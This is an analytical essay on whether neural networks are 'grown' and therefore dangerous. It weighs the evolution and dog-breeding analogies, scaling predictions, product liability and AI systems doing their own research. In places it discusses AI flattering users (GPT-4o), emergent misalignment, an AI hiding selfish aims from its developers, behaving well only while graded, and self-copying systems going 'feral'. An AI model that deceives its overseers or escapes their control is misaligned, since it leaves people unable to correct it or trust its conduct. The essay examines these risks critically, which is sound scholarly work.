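Large models are poorly understood, but that claim needs its own evidence. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had resolved the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. As Yudkowsky and Soares recount, Neel Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, eventually acknowledged that it wasn't true. John Carmack, a programmer who had endorsed the firm's claim, called it "clearly incorrect" and added that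 he didn't care much about the issue.

People can also predict things they don't understand. Doctors knew roughly what aspirin would do long before anyone could explain it, and brewers relied on yeast without knowing it existed. Amodei overlooks both examples when he calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A better reason to call it new is that a language model does so many different things. Doctors could watch for a limited number of effects in patients who took aspirin, but nobody can list all the requests a chatbot will receive.

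Amodei also writes that developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviours they didn't intend. That is too strong for behaviour close to what developers have tested. In Domingues and colleagues' control groups, models that learned from good advice showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, as one would expect. His claim is much more plausible for situations nobody has tried.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from "grown" to "dangerous". A network that reads handwritten postcodes is as grown as a chatbot, and nobody is afraid of it. Software written by hand can also kill. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of errors in its hand-written code. Anyone making the argument therefore needs a further reason to expect that a powerful network will do harm, and many of its defenders look for that reason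 in evolution.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning that training an AI for one thing may produce an AI that wants something else. The comparison appeals to them because evolution is the only process known to have produced a general intelligence. Elmore calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent", because both move towards better solutions in small local steps. She cites work by Oly Sourbut on the conditions under which the two are equivalent. Real populations and training runs meet such conditions only roughly.

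Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rejects one popular use of the comparison between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its developers' control. Those who expect it point out that evolution built human brains slowly, and that humans then advanced far faster than evolution had. Pope replies that when a generation of animals dies, nearly everything it learned in its lifetime is lost, and only a slight change in the balance of genes remains. Human progress sped up once people could pass on what they knew. AI training has no such loss to overcome, because the weights keep what the network learned from every earlier batch of examples.

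The two processes also act on different things. Natural selection changes genes, which set up a brain that then learns. Gradient descent changes the weights, which correspond more closely to what a brain has learned. Natural selection also had no overseer who could notice that people were using contraception and adjust the rewards, whereas OpenAI noticed that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic and began withdrawing it within three days.

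*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard is unreasonable, because people who ignored every historical case whose mechanism they understood and could not find in AI would lose nearly all the cases they argue from. This is a good reason to treat evolution as some evidence. But a precedent should count for much less when someone identifies the mechanism behind it and shows that the new case lacks that mechanism.

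The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, grants that evolution and training differ but says the differences don't affect his conclusion, because evolution selected for fitness and still produced minds with no concept of fitness among their motives. This example shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how often mismatches occur when someone is watching for them. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* asks whether the comparison has been useful for anything else. One answer offers a modest success, which is that the comparison correctly suggests that attackers who look for inputs that fool a network tend to beat its defenders.

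Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection and argue that this makes matters worse. The human genome's three billion bases hold about 750 megabytes. (The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much.) Natural selection couldn't fit a complete guide to lying in the genome, and making people who really were honest and friendly was a simpler way to make people who seemed so. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need for the simple solution.

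This idea is ingenious, but they offer no experiment that tests it. Research on emergent misalignment suggests a problem with it, because models that learned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If a network stored each pattern separately, training on one subject should have had little effect on the others. Networks therefore do seem to learn some general traits, which could be good or bad.

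Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that learning from human text makes a network human. They write that you don't have to become drunk to predict what a drunk person will say, or become friendly to imitate friendliness. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human text alone will make an AI kind, but a weaker one to developers who first use human text to give a model the concept of kindness and then reward it for acting kindly. Natural selection could never do that with fitness, because no early human had the concept. The remaining dispute is whether such training changes what a model aims at or only how it behaves while someone is grading it, and comparisons with evolution can't settle that.

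### Breeders and developers

Selective breeding is a closer comparison, since a breeder has a purpose. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this comparison in reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. Hendrycks used a standard definition, under which natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants reproduce. The AI market has all three, because companies build various models and copy the successful ones.

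Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets this definition, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. We can infer selfishness from natural selection only if the selection is blind. Biologists call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by that test too, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

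Boudry and Friederich compare whole models, whereas Elmore compares evolution with the changes inside a single training run. Breeding is a fairly good analogy for both cases, since developers choose the training examples as well as the models they keep. Developers have an advantage over breeders because gradient descent calculates which direction of change would help for each weight, while breeders have to wait for a puppy with the traits they want. Breeders, however, have the advantage of starting with an animal whose nature people have known for thousands of years.

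Breeding also shows that people can control an outcome without understanding it, and that control doesn't prevent by-products. People bred dogs long before they knew about genes. They bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs have trouble breathing as a result. Similarly, GPT-4o's friendliness was intended and its flattery was a by-product. However, a model's by-products can be harder to notice than a pug's wheezing, because a developer may need the right test to find them.

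Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some breeders select for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. An AI system that copied itself without human supervision would "go feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could be very dangerous.

They also consider a clever AI system that recognises what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That works against Hendrycks, who needed selection to produce the selfishness gradually. But it doesn't address the fear that a harmful aim could appear as a by-product of a single training run, as running right did in CoinRun. They acknowledge that their argument leaves such scenarios open.

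### How arbitrary is the result?

Another argument for danger is based on the number of possible networks, not on evolution. A vast number of networks would pass any given set of tests, but most of them would not do what the developers wanted in other situations. The developers would therefore need great luck to get the network they intended.

The weakness of this argument is that training doesn't pick at random from a list of behaviours. Suppose a chatbot has passed every test but could behave well or badly in each of ten untested situations. That makes 1,024 combinations, and the chatbot behaves well throughout in only one. If all the combinations were equally likely, the chance of that one would be about 0.1%. But large networks seem to tend to compute simple functions, as the theorem in *Deep lifts* and the experiments with random weights suggested. In that case, nearly all the probability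 might go to two rules, "do what helps the user" and "do what earns a high rating". The chance of good behaviour then depends on which rule training is more likely to produce, not on the number of combinations.

Defenders can answer that the simplest rule may not be the intended one. In CoinRun, "run right" was simpler than "find the coin". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simpler solutions but maintain that it can reach a far wider range of solutions than natural selection can. A preference for simple functions therefore makes the result more predictable without making it good. The predictability still helps developers, because they can try to tell a few likely rules apart with further examples, as researchers did by moving the coin.

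Their book also suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ between two runs of the same training. Retraining experiments support this only in part. Networks that differed only in their random seed did about equally well on ordinary tests but sometimes differed widely on unusual ones. Those experiments measured the accuracy of small networks, and nobody has trained a leading chatbot from scratch many times to see whether its preferences vary.

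### Knowledge without a blueprint

An engineer who wants to know why a bridge has a certain beam can look at the drawings and calculations made before it was built. A network's learned mechanisms have no equivalent records. The training code specifies how the weights were updated, and the weight file contains their final values, but neither includes a reason for any particular mechanism. The blogger segyges notes in *Do we understand how neural networks* that nobody can read the training code and work out what poem a model will write. People learn that, and most other things about a finished network, by running it.

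Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds. The explanation is correct but at the wrong level for someone who wants to understand the gears. Likewise, the rule for multiplying and adding weights accounts for every output of a language model but doesn't explain what the model is doing with the numbers.

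They also give an example of what experiments can achieve. Several language models used to rank 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, looked at which parts of Llama 3.1 8B were most active when it made this mistake. Some were usually active on text about dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration but points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

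Kambhampati compares such work to biology, where researchers also work without proofs. He thinks computer scientists may resist the shift, because their ideal has long been a program that is correct by construction, meaning that the way it was built guarantees that it works. Researchers who study networks have great advantages over biologists, because they can read every number in a network, make exact copies, change one part and run the same input again. Their main obstacle is the number of parts. Amodei says Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

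As in other sciences, researchers who study networks can often predict averages better than individual cases. Each time engineers multiply a language model's training computation by the same factor, the part of its loss that training can remove tends to shrink by a constant proportion. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7, and three small models reach losses of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.34, each using ten times the computation of the one before. The excess over 1.7 is 1, 0.8 and 0.64, so it falls by a fifth each time. The next model should have an excess of about 0.51 and a loss of about 2.21. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss in this way from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

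You can't tell much about a particular ability from the average loss. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 4 to 0, its average loss drops by only 0.0004, which is too small to stand out in the curve even though the model has learned arithmetic. Abilities that require many correct steps can also appear suddenly. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing ten steps in a row from 35% to 90%. So engineers can know fairly accurately how well their next model will predict text and still be surprised by what it can do.

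### Who is responsible

A court can hold a company responsible for a neural network without first deciding whether networks are grown. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. Her claims included defective design. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the case go ahead. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The alleged defects included a lack of proper age checks, and someone could have specified those checks without knowing anything about the weights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

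The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, even if nobody intended the fault. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. If a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. Saying that a network was grown is therefore a poor excuse under these rules, because the company chose to sell a product with unpredictable by-products.

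### When AI systems make the choices

Programs already make some of the choices about architecture, loss, data and optimiser that the argument has so far assumed people make. The searches for architectures and learning rules are examples. Language models now also do much of the work of the researchers who would otherwise make these choices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

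Reproducing someone's results requires few decisions about what to study. A second experiment at Anthropic came closer to testing such decisions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so the comparison may overstate Claude's ability, but research consists largely of such choices.

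The Next Web also reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of its own code. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how many of the decisions that shape the next model are Claude's. For example, Claude could write the code for a hundred small experiments while a person decides in one meeting what the model is for.

AI systems could make networks more designed in the strict sense. If Claude compares the alternatives before picking a loss function and can explain its choice, it has specified that loss as fully as an engineer would have, provided that an AI system can count as "someone". The human share of the design might shrink, however. Boudry and Friederich note that an AI system that planned its own successors would not be selecting blindly, but it would no longer be domesticated either. By their criterion, people stay in control as long as they decide which models to train, copy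 and release.

That criterion may be too easy to meet. If an engineer reads Claude's reasons for a new loss function, checks them and agrees, she has chosen the loss function herself, even though she didn't think of it. If she can't follow the reasons and approves the proposal because Claude's last ten turned out well, she is closer to the engineer who trained twenty networks and kept the one with the best score. She has a good reason to trust Claude, but she can't explain why the loss function has the form it does.
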